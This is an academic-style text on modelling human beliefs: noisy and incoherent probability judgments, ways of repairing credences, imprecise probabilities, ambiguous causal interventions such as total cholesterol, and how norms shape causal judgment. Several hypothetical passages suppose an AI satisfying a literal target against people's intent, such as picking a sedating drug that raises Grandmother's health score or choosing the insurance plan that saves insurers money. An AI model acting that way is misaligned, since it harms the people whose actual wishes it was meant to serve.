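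Credences also depend on how a question divides an event into cases. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the probability that a death in the United States is due to natural causes at 58%. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) recounts that when cases are listed within a single question, typical examples tend to raise the estimate and unlikely ones tend to lower it. The family's estimate of the chance that Grandmother is unwell may therefore depend on whether the modeller asks about illness in general or separately about infections, falls and everything else.

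### Coherent beliefs behind noisy answers

People who give inconsistent probabilities may have incoherent beliefs, or they may have coherent beliefs that they report badly. The modeller has an underlying distribution to recover only in the second case.

Costello and Watts defend the second reading. In their model, a person estimates the probability of A by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which A happened, but misreads each episode with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

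(1 − d) · P(A) + d · (1 − P(A)) = P(A) + d − 2d · P(A)

which lies closer to 0.5 than P(A) does. With d at 0.1, a family that believes Grandmother has a 0.088 chance of being unwell will say 0.17 on average. A modeller who knew d could work backwards to 0.088.

The same formula predicts that estimates for the n separate cases that make up an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole event, by (n − 1)d on average. With three cases, the gap of 0.15 for natural causes would require a d of 0.075. The formula also predicts that estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 1 on average, as people's estimates do.

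Conjunction fallacies arise because the estimates vary from one occasion to the next. If nearly all bank tellers like Linda are feminists, the two probabilities are close, and the conjunction will often get the higher estimate. In the simple model this can't happen more than half the time, so the model can't produce a rate of 85%. A later version assumes more noise for conjunctions. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.10 for "bank teller" and 0.09 for the conjunction, with d at 0.1 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The average estimate is then higher for the conjunction (0.21) than for "bank teller" (0.18).

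Costello and Watts's main test uses a sum in which the noise should cancel:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Probability theory requires this sum to be 0, and the simple model predicts that it will average 0. When 83 people estimated the chances of Irish weather such as "cloudy", "cold" and "cloudy and cold", they committed the conjunction fallacy 49% of the time, yet the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Rules of thumb that ignore probability theory would not obviously produce errors that cancel this closely. In a second experiment, with 66 people, the same sum averaged −3.90 and a similar one averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pool them to get a mean of almost exactly 0, but if we treat the answers as independent, each mean is more than three standard errors from 0.

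Zhu and colleagues offer a different reason for the pull towards 0.5. Their Bayesian sampler, like the mutation sampler, imagines a small number of cases. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut and sees it hit shouldn't conclude that she will always hit. If the event occurs in S of N imagined cases, the model gives

estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of a prior assumption that treats an event and its opposite alike. With β = 1, a single hit gives an estimate of 2/3. On average the estimates match those of the noise model with

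d = β / (N + 2β)

so eight imagined cases with β = 1 have the same effect as misreading one episode in ten. The correction makes estimates more accurate if the prior is roughly right, but it costs coherence. Suppose the one imagined throw also knocks the coconut off. The person then gives 2/3 to hitting it, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first.

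The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues chose pairs of closely related weather words to make this difference show. Under the noise model, eight sums should average 0, but seven of them reliably differed from 0. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants, and of 52 of 84 in another experiment with less closely related words. For individual answers, the sampler did better if people imagine 17 cases or fewer, but the noise model did as well or better when larger samples were allowed. Zhu and colleagues concede that a small change to the noise model would give it the same averages as their sampler.

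The variability of people's answers also helps tell the models apart. If someone is sure an event won't happen, with d at 0.1 and eight cases, her answers scatter around 0.1 on the noise model because she sometimes misreads a case, whereas on the sampler she answers 0.1 every time because she never imagines the event. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues worked out how variance should change with the average answer on each model and found that the data favoured small samples corrected by a prior.

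### Quantum models and other challenges

Quantum-probability models drop the assumption that the answers come from a single distribution. They represent a state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and each possible "yes" as a direction. The probability of a yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, and after a yes the arrow turns to point that way. Suppose "feminist" lies 30 degrees from the arrow for Linda and "bank teller" lies 75 degrees from it on the same side. The probability of a yes to "bank teller" alone is 0.07. But someone who considers "feminist" first says yes with probability 0.75 and is then only 45 degrees from "bank teller", so the probability of a yes to both is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. If "bank teller" is considered first, the probability of a yes to both is 0.03.

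*Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) shows that such models can produce the fallacy only if they also predict order effects for the same questions. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) provides some evidence of these effects, reporting larger conjunction errors when people rated the conjunction first. The basic Bayesian sampler predicts no order effects, though Zhu and colleagues expect that a version that draws samples more realistically would predict them.

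In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) combine quantum rules with a sampling process. They argue from a large new data set that the combination improves on the Bayesian sampler, and they report an unexpected general tendency to overestimate probabilities. In a separate comparison of three models, Huang and Busemeyer looked at 16 sums that should each equal 1. The quantum model did better on these sums than the other two models. It also best captured the finding that people who do well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers commit fewer fallacies, though Huang and Busemeyer found limitations in it too.

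Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) had people judge the probabilities of dice rolls, and none of the three models in its usual form fits the results. All three models pull judgments towards 0.5, but people's answers leaned towards values below 0.5. With an asymmetric prior, the Bayesian sampler can reproduce how the answers varied. *Noise and Bias* describes two experiments, one of them on probability judgments, in which a mixture of noise and mental shortcuts explained the results but neither did alone.

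The proponents of each model have run most of the tests that favour it, and Sundh's co-authors include all three inventors of the Bayesian sampler. There is good evidence that much of the incoherence in judgments about familiar things like weather comes from how people produce numbers. The evidence is much weaker for the Linda problem, where the wording alone shifts the answers. If the quantum account is right about such cases, removing noise will not uncover a single distribution.

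### Repairing three credences

A modeller can replace incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones. Let A be the event that a grandmother catches flu before a family wedding, and B the event that she misses the wedding. Her daughter says P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.4, which is incoherent because P(A and B) can't exceed P(A).

A bookmaker could exploit these numbers. He sells the daughter a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if Grandmother catches flu and misses the wedding, and he buys from her a ticket for 0.30 that pays 1 if Grandmother catches flu. These trades leave the daughter down 0.10. If Grandmother catches flu and misses the wedding, the two payouts cancel out. If Grandmother catches flu but goes to the wedding, the daughter owes another 1. If Grandmother doesn't catch flu, neither ticket pays, so the daughter loses at least 0.10 in every case.

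To find the nearest coherent set in squared distance, we choose a, b and c to minimize

(a − 0.3)² + (b − 0.6)² + (c − 0.4)²

subject to the laws of probability. The one that matters here is that c can't exceed a. B can stay where it is, and the other two meet halfway, which gives 0.35, 0.6 and 0.35.

*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), by Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel, gives a reason to prefer such a repair. If the distance suits the way we score accuracy, moving to the nearest coherent set improves the score however things turn out. For example, we can score each credence by its squared difference from the truth, so that lower is better. The daughter's total then falls from 1.01 to 1.005 if Grandmother has flu and misses the wedding, from 1.01 to 0.905 if she has flu but attends, from 0.41 to 0.405 if she misses it without having flu, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if neither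 happens.

But the answer depends on what the modeller counts as near.

| Method | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Squared changes, with P(A) counting three times as much | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Squared changes, with P(not A) = 0.7 also on the list | 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| Absolute changes | anything from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.60 | the same as P(A) |
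| Squared changes after removing assumed noise | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The extra credence in the third row, P(not A) = 0.7, follows from P(A) = 0.3, so it adds no information about the daughter. It still changes the repair because the method now counts her belief about flu twice. The last row assumes the noise levels from the Linda example, 0.1 for single events and 0.15 for conjunctions. Undoing that noise gives 0.25, 0.63 and 0.36. These values are still incoherent because individual answers also contain random error, so the modeller still has to find the nearest coherent set.

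If we look for the repair with the smallest total absolute change, a whole range of repairs tie at 0.10, which is also the amount the bookmaker can be sure of winning. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares measures based on guaranteed losses with measures based on distance, and favours one measure of loss and a distance that corresponds to it. As the tie shows, a measure can be a reasonable way to quantify how incoherent somebody is without picking out a single repair.

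### Ranges in place of single numbers

Perhaps the modeller shouldn't have demanded exact probabilities. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley gives each event a lower and an upper probability, which he interprets as prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least she would sell it for. At prices in between, she may decline to trade. The probability distributions consistent with all her limits form a credal set.

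Fabio Cozman's *Credal Networks* (2000) combines such sets with causal graphs. Each variable gets a set of possible probabilities given its direct causes. In the most common version, the network represents every distribution we can build by choosing one member from each set. Suppose the family says only that Grandmother's chance of infection is between 0.1 and 0.3. She is unwell with probability 0.44 × P(I), so P(W=1) lies between 0.868 and 0.956.

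This describes the family's hesitation better than a figure of 0.912 would. But imprecision represents indecision, and the daughter's trouble was inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule holds for upper and lower probabilities too. If we widen each of her three credences by 0.02 in both directions, P(A) is at most 0.32 and P(A and B) at least 0.38, and still no distribution fits. One fits only once P(A) can be as high as P(A and B), which requires

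0.3 + ε ≥ 0.4 − ε

or a widening ε of at least 0.05. At exactly 0.05, every distribution that fits has P(A) = P(A and B) = 0.35, which brings us back to the squared-distance repair, except that P(B) may be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The daughter may also have felt no hesitation about any of her numbers, in which case the ranges attribute to her a doubt that she doesn't have.

### What the ranges cost

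Imprecision accumulates across links. If Grandmother's looks depend on her health by the exact figures used so far, the chance that she looks tired lies between 0.33 and 0.38. If the chance that she looks tired while well is also imprecise, between 0.2 and 0.4, the range widens to between 0.23 and 0.47. After a few more such links, the range may be too wide to be of much use.

New information can also widen a range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose a nurse who knows whether Grandmother has an infection tosses a fair coin out of sight. She tells the family only whether the two match, where heads matches an infection and tails matches no infection. Before she speaks, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. If she says they match, the probability of heads becomes P(I), the probability of infection, which is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.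 If she says they don't, it is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The family knows in advance that either answer will widen their range for the probability of heads.

Computation also becomes harder, because two extreme values for each of 30 uncertain entries give about a billion combinations. Some methods avoid checking them all in many cases, but Cassio de Campos and Cozman showed in 2005 that the problem is hard in general, even for graphs with at most one path between any two variables. Computation on such graphs is easy for ordinary Bayesian networks.

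Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their probability ranges overlap. Making sure that Grandmother takes her medicine puts her chance of being well between 0.94 and 0.98, which overlaps with the original range of 0.868 to 0.956. The ranges alone don't show which option is better, but both depend on the same unknown P(I), and the medicine raises her chance by 0.24 × P(I) whatever its value. Now suppose that making sure she takes it requires a daily visit that she hates, which the family considers as bad as a drop of 0.05 in her chance of being well. The medicine raises her chance by between 0.024 and 0.072, so the visits are worthwhile for some possible values of P(I) and not for others. A cautious rule compares the worst cases, 0.89 with the visits and 0.868 without, and recommends the visits. In this case, using the rule amounts to assuming that P(I) is 0.3, which the family declined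 to say.

### Treating the repair as the daughter's own beliefs

The repaired distribution can imply beliefs the daughter never stated, so an AI system that needs one distribution should not assume that the repaired one is hers. In every row of the table, P(A) equals P(A and B), which means that flu is certain to keep Grandmother away from the wedding. This certainty arises because the repair moves the daughter's credences only as far as the laws of probability require, which leaves them at the edge of what those laws allow. An AI acting on the result would see no reason to arrange a wheelchair and a seat near the door in case Grandmother has flu and insists on coming.

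The repair also ignores what caused the conflict. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians with their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. Someone who accepts that her numbers conflict can usually say which one she would give up, and her correction may be far from the nearest consistent numbers. The daughter might explain that by 0.4 she meant the chance that flu, *if* Grandmother caught it, would keep her at home. The daughter's credence in both things happening is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is consistent with the other two numbers, while the squared-distance repair gave 0.35.

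## Interventions that everyday variables leave undefined

Grandmother's daughter says, "If Mum were healthier, she would come to the wedding." The family's model represents this supposition as do(W=1), which doesn't specify what makes Grandmother healthier. A new medicine and a hip operation might improve her health score equally but have very different effects on whether she comes. This problem is separate from the vagueness of "well" and would remain even if the family could measure health exactly.

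### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward describes an intervention as an idealized experimental manipulation, a process from outside that changes a variable X. In his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), he sets four conditions for a process I to count as an intervention on X when we want to know the effect of X on Y:

1. I causes X.
2. While I operates, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
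3. I affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all.
4. I is independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

A nurse who makes sure Grandmother takes her medicine may meet all four conditions. If the nurse also cooks for Grandmother, she breaks the third, because the meals affect Grandmother's health too. If she visits only patients who are already very ill, she breaks the fourth.

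Everyday suppositions rarely come with a process that meets these conditions. The hip operation would make Grandmother healthier but keep her at home for weeks while she recovers, which breaks the third condition. "If the economy were stronger" has a similar problem. Economists often measure an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2023) gives the example of an economist who wants to know how GDP affects average income. But nothing can raise GDP without changing at least one of its components, and each may affect incomes differently. Governments also tend to spend more in a recession, so their spending is not independent of the other things that affect incomes.

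The meaning of "if he were taller" depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. If he wants to reach a shelf, standing on a box is enough. To ask whether he would have been more confident at school, we have to suppose that he was taller as a boy, and better food in childhood might have raised both his height and his marks.

In an SCM, do(X=x) needs no such process, because it only replaces an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* warn against treating interventions as pure calculation, because we could calculate backwards from a changed present to a changed past without the present being a cause of the past. The arrows of an SCM rule out that calculation, but they don't guarantee that the result of do(W=1) matches the effects of any actual way of making Grandmother well.

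### Total cholesterol

Doctors often report total cholesterol, which we can simplify as the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Suppose each unit of LDL raises the risk of heart disease by 0.2 percentage points and each unit of HDL lowers it by 0.3. A patient has 120 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, for a total of 170. What happens to the patient's risk if we raise the total to 190?

- If the rise is all LDL, the risk changes by 20 × 0.2 = +4 points.
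- If it is all HDL, the risk changes by 20 × (−0.3) = −6 points.
- If it is half of each, the risk changes by 10 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.3 = −1 point.

So do(total=190) has no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such a manipulation ambiguous because setting the total doesn't determine the values of the variables that cause the outcome. In their invented example, LDL and HDL are each high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. If the total is set to medium, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 when LDL is high and 0.1 when HDL is high. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same manipulation can greatly raise or lower the risk.

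Among people whose total cholesterol is medium without any intervention, the rate of heart disease is 0.61. That rate depends on how often each combination of HDL and LDL occurs in the population, and a particular diet need not produce it. Even a randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the trial drug happened to raise HDL and lower LDL, the researchers would find a rate of 0.1 and couldn't tell from their data that another drug could give 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines prefer to report the whole range of effects or to answer "can't tell". A researcher could also assign probabilities to the different ways of changing the total.

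Whether a variable is too coarse depends on which effect is being studied. If heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, either way of setting it to medium would give the same risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate. But a disease that depended on HDL alone would still have a probability of 0.9 if total cholesterol were set one way and 0.2 if it were set the other way.

### The dispute over obesity

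In epidemiology, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman (2008) raised this problem in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, criticizing studies that estimate the effect of body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) on mortality. These studies rely on consistency, the condition that a person whose index is in fact 25 has the same outcome she would have had if an intervention had set it to 25. But exercise, dieting and surgery can all bring an index down to 25, and they may have different effects on how long she lives. The outcome under "an index of 25" is therefore undefined until researchers specify the intervention.

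Hernán and Taubman argued that leaving an intervention unspecified also makes it harder to compare similar groups. For example, people who exercise more tend to weigh less and live longer. If the intervention is a diet, researchers should adjust for exercise, but if the intervention is exercise, adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. In *Does Water Kill?* (2016), Hernán accepted that no description of an intervention is ever complete. He asked researchers to keep adding detail until no meaningful vagueness remains, which leaves experts to judge what is meaningful.

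Others objected that this would exclude too many causes. Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce argued in 2016 that epidemiologists can study causes such as sex, race and obesity without first describing a way to change them. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, treated do(x) as an ideal intervention that is informative even when nobody can carry it out. If we know how a tax on soft drinks affects obesity and how obesity affects mortality, we can work out how the tax would affect mortality through obesity. A separate arrow represents any effect of soft drinks on mortality that bypasses obesity.

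Both sides have a point, because a variable that nobody can change is different from one that people can change in ways that have different effects. Nobody can move the moon, but the effect on the tides of moving it closer is reasonably definite. Total cholesterol is easy to change, but the effect is indefinite because it depends on how much of the change is in LDL. Pearl's reply works for the moon, and for obesity to the extent that the problem comes from side effects. It doesn't work for total cholesterol, because LDL is part of the total rather than a side effect that we could represent with a separate arrow. Body mass index has some of the same problem, because ten kilograms of fat and ten kilograms of muscle change it by the same amount.

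### Variables that can't move separately

An SCM lets us intervene on any set of variables at once. If a model contains LDL, HDL and their total, we can set them to 120, 70 and 180, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190. Logic can also rule out combinations of values. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. In the family's model, do(W=1) can make Grandmother well while she still has an untreated infection. This is consistent if infection only *causes* her to be unwell, but contradictory if being free of infection is part of what the family means by "well".

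People use overlapping variables all the time, and a model of their beliefs should be able to contain them. This is a reason not to exclude such variables from the same model, which would otherwise be an obvious principle for choosing variables. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) argues that modellers need such principles because causal claims are relative to a model.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) changes the formalism to allow this. It adds a set C of allowed states to the variables, S, and equations, F, of a standard model. The model becomes (S, F, C), and a solution must satisfy the equations and belong to C. Some variables can also go without an equation. The total needs none, because C contains only states in which it equals the sum.

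This creates a new difficulty, which they illustrate with temperature. Suppose the temperature is 35 degrees Celsius, or 95 Fahrenheit, and a vulnerable patient gets heat stroke at 40 Celsius. The outside conditions determine the Celsius variable through an equation, and a constraint ties Fahrenheit to it. If we set Fahrenheit to 104, the equation still holds Celsius at 35. The constraint doesn't allow that combination, so the model has no solution. In this logic, a claim counts as true if it holds in every solution. Since there are none, it counts as true both that the patient gets heat stroke and that she doesn't.

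Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that *disconnects* a variable by deleting its equation, so that the constraints determine its value. If Celsius is disconnected and Fahrenheit is set to 104, the model correctly predicts 40 degrees Celsius and heat stroke.

For the patient with a total of 170, we specify how the total changes by choosing which variables to disconnect. If we set it to 190 and disconnect LDL, HDL stays at 50 and LDL rises to 140. If we disconnect HDL, LDL stays at 120 and HDL rises to 70. Disconnecting both allows every split that adds up to 190, so neither "the risk rises" nor "the risk falls" is true.

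Geometry provides another example. A point 3 units across and 4 up is 5 from the origin, and there are several ways to move it to 4 across. Sliding it sideways leaves it 4 up, sliding it directly away from the origin puts it about 5.3 up, and rotating it around the origin brings it down to 3 up. All three set the horizontal coordinate to 4, but the first holds the point's height fixed, the second its direction from the origin, and the third its distance from the origin.

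The same difficulty arises in philosophy of mind. If mental states depend on brain states, nobody can change a pain without also changing the brain, and the brain change may have its own effects. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, recounts his earlier argument that Woodward's account therefore conflicts with the view that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them. Others responded with revised versions that avoid the conflict.

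### Four repairs

A modeller who finds that an intervention is ambiguous can do several things about it.

| Repair | What setting the total to 190 becomes | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Split the variable | Separate settings of LDL and HDL | Definite for each pair of settings |
| Specify the manner of change | A total of 190 with HDL held at 50 | +4 points |
| Take a distribution over manners | All LDL three times in four, otherwise all HDL | +1.5 points on average |
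| Restrict the allowed interventions | Not a permitted question | None |

Splitting gives the most information, but the person's world model may not contain the finer variables. Many people worry about their cholesterol without having heard of LDL. It is also unclear when to stop splitting. Beckers and colleagues' model divides cholesterol into three kinds, and a further division might matter for some other disease. If the modeller stops once the remaining differences don't affect the outcome, the right level of detail depends on which outcome the person cares about.

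Specifying how an intervention is carried out keeps the person's variables unchanged but replaces one question with many. Restricting the interventions is the simplest repair and fits the definition of an abstraction map, which already depends on a list of the interventions that the coarse model allows. But people ask what would happen if Grandmother were healthier, and a model that excludes this intervention omits part of what they believe.

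### When a coarse variable loses something that matters

The third repair has the most developed theory. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, start from the abstract invariance condition, which earlier definitions of abstraction require. Let τ map fine states to coarse ones. If τ(a) = τ(b), then a and b must have the same downstream effects, as described in the coarse variables, for all outside inputs. Total cholesterol violates this condition because LDL of 140 with HDL of 50 and LDL of 120 with HDL of 70 both give a total of 190, but the risks differ by 10 points. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, recounts that conflicting results about total cholesterol were the motivating example for an earlier theory of when two causal models are consistent.

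The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Carbohydrate has roughly 4 calories per gram and fat has roughly 9, so 90 grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat both contain about 360 calories. If food affected weight only through its calories, the two would be interchangeable in a study of weight, but not in a study of blood sugar.

Xia and Bareinboim's main example has three insurance plans. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3 and 10% under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap. An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap wants to know the chance of approval if someone buys a cheap plan. The answer is 90% or 10%, depending on whether the person buys plan 1 or plan 2.

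In what they call a projected abstraction, the lost detail becomes an additional outside input, and setting the coarse variable means drawing one of the matching fine values at random. The chance of drawing a fine value c when the coarse variable is set to v is

P(c | τ(c) = v, direct causes)

so each fine value is as likely as it would ordinarily be, given v and the variable's direct causes. The first company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so a cheap plan from it is plan 1 with probability 0.8. The chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells the two plans in the opposite proportions, which gives 0.26. If each company has half the customers, the overall figure is 0.5.

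A more personal rule would give each customer the cheap plan she would have bought anyway, but it doesn't define a plan for someone who would have bought the expensive one. It also makes the plan depend on unobserved facts about the customer, which makes effects harder to estimate from data.

In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan. When "cheap" replaces the plan, knowing the company still helps to predict approval, so the projected model needs an additional arrow directly from company to approval. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, Xia and Bareinboim reduced each image to "light" or "dark". A model with the additional arrow became more accurate as it got more data, while one without it could not learn the right answer.

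People could also seem to violate the causal Markov condition if they reasoned correctly about fine detail but answered in coarse terms, because a distant cause would give them information about the detail that the coarse variable leaves out. This may account for some violations outside the laboratory, where "high" and "low" cover many different states. It doesn't easily explain the experiment in which the violation nearly disappeared after a change to an irrelevant link.

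A projected abstraction gives the effect of a cheap plan on the assumption that people get cheap plans in the usual way. Suppose an AI system has to move everyone to a cheap plan and also saves the insurers money. It could choose plan 2 every time, and the approval rate would be 0.1. The figure of 0.5 would still be correct for the population it came from, but it would not predict the approval rate under the AI's choice.

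### Which change the daughter has in mind

Suppose the wedding is in ten days, and the medicine and the hip operation would each raise Grandmother's health score by 20 points. She would come with probability 0.8 after the medicine and 0.1 after the operation. Her daughter's phrase "if Mum were healthier" therefore doesn't determine the probability that Grandmother would come, because it leaves out how her health improved.

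She may have a particular change in mind. If the family has been talking about the infection all week, she probably means that it clears up, and the modeller can write down that change. She may also mean whatever usually makes her mother healthier. If that is the medicine nine times in ten and the operation otherwise, the probability that Grandmother comes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, which is near enough to justify the remark.

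Or she may picture her mother looking well and walking into the church without picturing how her mother got better. The modeller could ask about the medicine and the operation separately, and if her answers agreed, it would hardly matter which she meant. If they differ, he can ask which she meant, but she may work out her reply on the spot. People who build a small model for each question could easily leave out how a change comes about until someone mentions it.

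This matters more for wishes than for predictions. The family wants Grandmother to be healthier, and if they have pictured how, they have pictured the ordinary ways old women get better. An AI may find a drug that raises her score by 20 points and leaves her asleep most of the day. Writing their wish as W=1 would count the drug as a success. A distribution over the usual ways of getting better would give it almost no weight, because hardly anyone recovers like that. The daughter could say at once that the drug's effect is not what she meant, even if she had never had a definite alternative in mind.

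## How norms shape causal and counterfactual judgment

A drug that leaves Grandmother asleep most of the day is both unusual and unacceptable, and either fact would explain why her daughter hadn't pictured it. Researchers use the term "normality" for both how usual an event is and how well it accords with what ought to happen. Normality affects which alternatives people imagine and what they call a cause.

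Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, showed that norms shape causal judgments with a story about pens. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders to the professors. One day, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants rated either the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem or the statement that the assistant did, from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). The averages were 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

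Let P=1 if the professor takes a pen, A=1 if the assistant does, and R=1 if the receptionist has a problem. The only equation is

R = min(P, A)

The equation stays the same if P and A are swapped. There would have been no problem if either person had left the pens alone, so nothing in the graph or the equation singles out the professor.

The effect was smaller when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) reports average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of 4.05 for the professor, barely above the midpoint, and 2.51 for the assistant. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant did the same thing in both versions.

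Rules matter even when they conflict with habits. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version in which professors always broke the rules by taking pens, while assistants never took them although they were allowed to. People still tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant hadn't. In another study, people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about whether those who performed the relevant actions had caused the outcome.

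### When either person is enough

In the pen story, the professor's act contributed to the problem only because the assistant took a pen too. Icard and colleagues also tested cases where one person's act would have been enough. In one of their four stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector responds to one person, and others read that it needs two. Suzy is always allowed in the room, but Billy is allowed in only in some versions. A further experiment replaced permitted and forbidden acts with likely and unlikely events. The figures are average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the person or event in Billy's position caused the outcome.

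| Experiment | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, both causes needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules, either cause enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Likelihood, both causes needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Likelihood, either cause enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People judged Billy to be more of a cause when he broke a rule if the detector needed two people, and less of one if it needed only one. Both patterns held across the stories, though the increase was smaller in a story that ended well, perhaps because people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good outcome. The analysis included answers from 426 people for rules and 370 for likelihood.

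### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock add a separate normality ranking of worlds to the SCM. A "world" gives every variable in the model a value, whether or not the equations allow that combination. They write s ⪰ s′ when world s is at least as normal as world s′. Some pairs of worlds are not ranked, for example when one breaks a law and the other contains a freak accident.

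Halpern and Hitchcock combine this ordering with an existing definition of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and an outcome it brought about. To show that an event was a cause, we look for a world in which neither it nor the outcome happens, subject to limits on what else may change. They call such a world a witness and require it to be at least as normal as what really happened. They expect people to prefer the cause with the most normal witness. In the witness for the professor, only the assistant takes a pen, so everyone follows the rule. That world is more normal than the witness for the assistant, in which only the professor takes one, so the professor is the better cause.

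The same method explains why people blame a fire on the match rather than the oxygen, since a world without oxygen is very abnormal. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, its presence becomes a good candidate for the cause.

The account can also represent disagreements between people who accept the same equations. Suppose a homeowner is away in hot weather, her neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. Some philosophers hold that a failure to act is never a cause, others that it is, and others that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. Each position corresponds to a different ordering of the same worlds. This flexibility is intentional, but the account predicts nothing until someone supplies the ordering, and a modeller who chooses the ordering after hearing a person's verdict has explained very little.

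Ranking the worlds by normality needn't take much work. The family's five yes-or-no variables give 32 worlds, but *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), a companion paper, argues that the equations often determine much of the order. For example, if head injuries cause headaches, an injury followed by a headache is more normal than an injury without one. The modeller then mainly has to specify which events are typical to begin with, and any exceptions.

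The ordering explains the reversal less well. When one person is enough to set off the detector, the witness for both Billy and Suzy is an empty room. The two of them tie whether or not Billy was allowed in, so the ordering doesn't explain why breaking the rule lowers his rating.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues' formula predicts the reversal. They start from the idea that people judge a cause C by imagining alternatives, and that normal events come to mind more readily:

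1. Imagine C happening or not happening. It happens with a probability equal to its normality, n_C, a number between 0 and 1.
2. If it doesn't happen, keep the other cause as it was and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether C was necessary, and it is an ordinary counterfactual.
3. If it does happen, imagine the other cause afresh and check whether the outcome still occurs. This tests whether C is sufficient.
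4. Repeat, and take the proportion of tests that C passes.

Over many repetitions this gives

strength = (1 − n_C) × necessity + n_C × sufficiency

When both causes, C and A, are needed, C's necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is n_A, the normality of A, because C works only if A is present. C's strength is therefore 1 − n_C + n_C × n_A. When either cause is enough and both happened, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is n_C.

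Suppose taking a pen has a normality of 0.1 for the professor and 0.9 for the assistant. The professor's causal strength is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the assistant's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the receptionist had needed two pens, so that one missing pen was enough to cause the problem, the professor's strength would be 0.1 and the assistant's would be 0.9.

The normality of 0.1 reflects the rule against professors taking pens, not how often they take them, since the professors in the story usually do. These normalities are therefore not the family's or anyone else's probabilities. Icard and colleagues assume that people blend rules and frequencies but do not say how. They also do not directly test whether people imagine cases this way.

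### Correlation across imagined cases

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people imagine variations close to what happened and judge how strongly the cause and the outcome go together across them. For an event that did happen and has prior probability p, the chance of imagining it again is

s + (1 − s) × p

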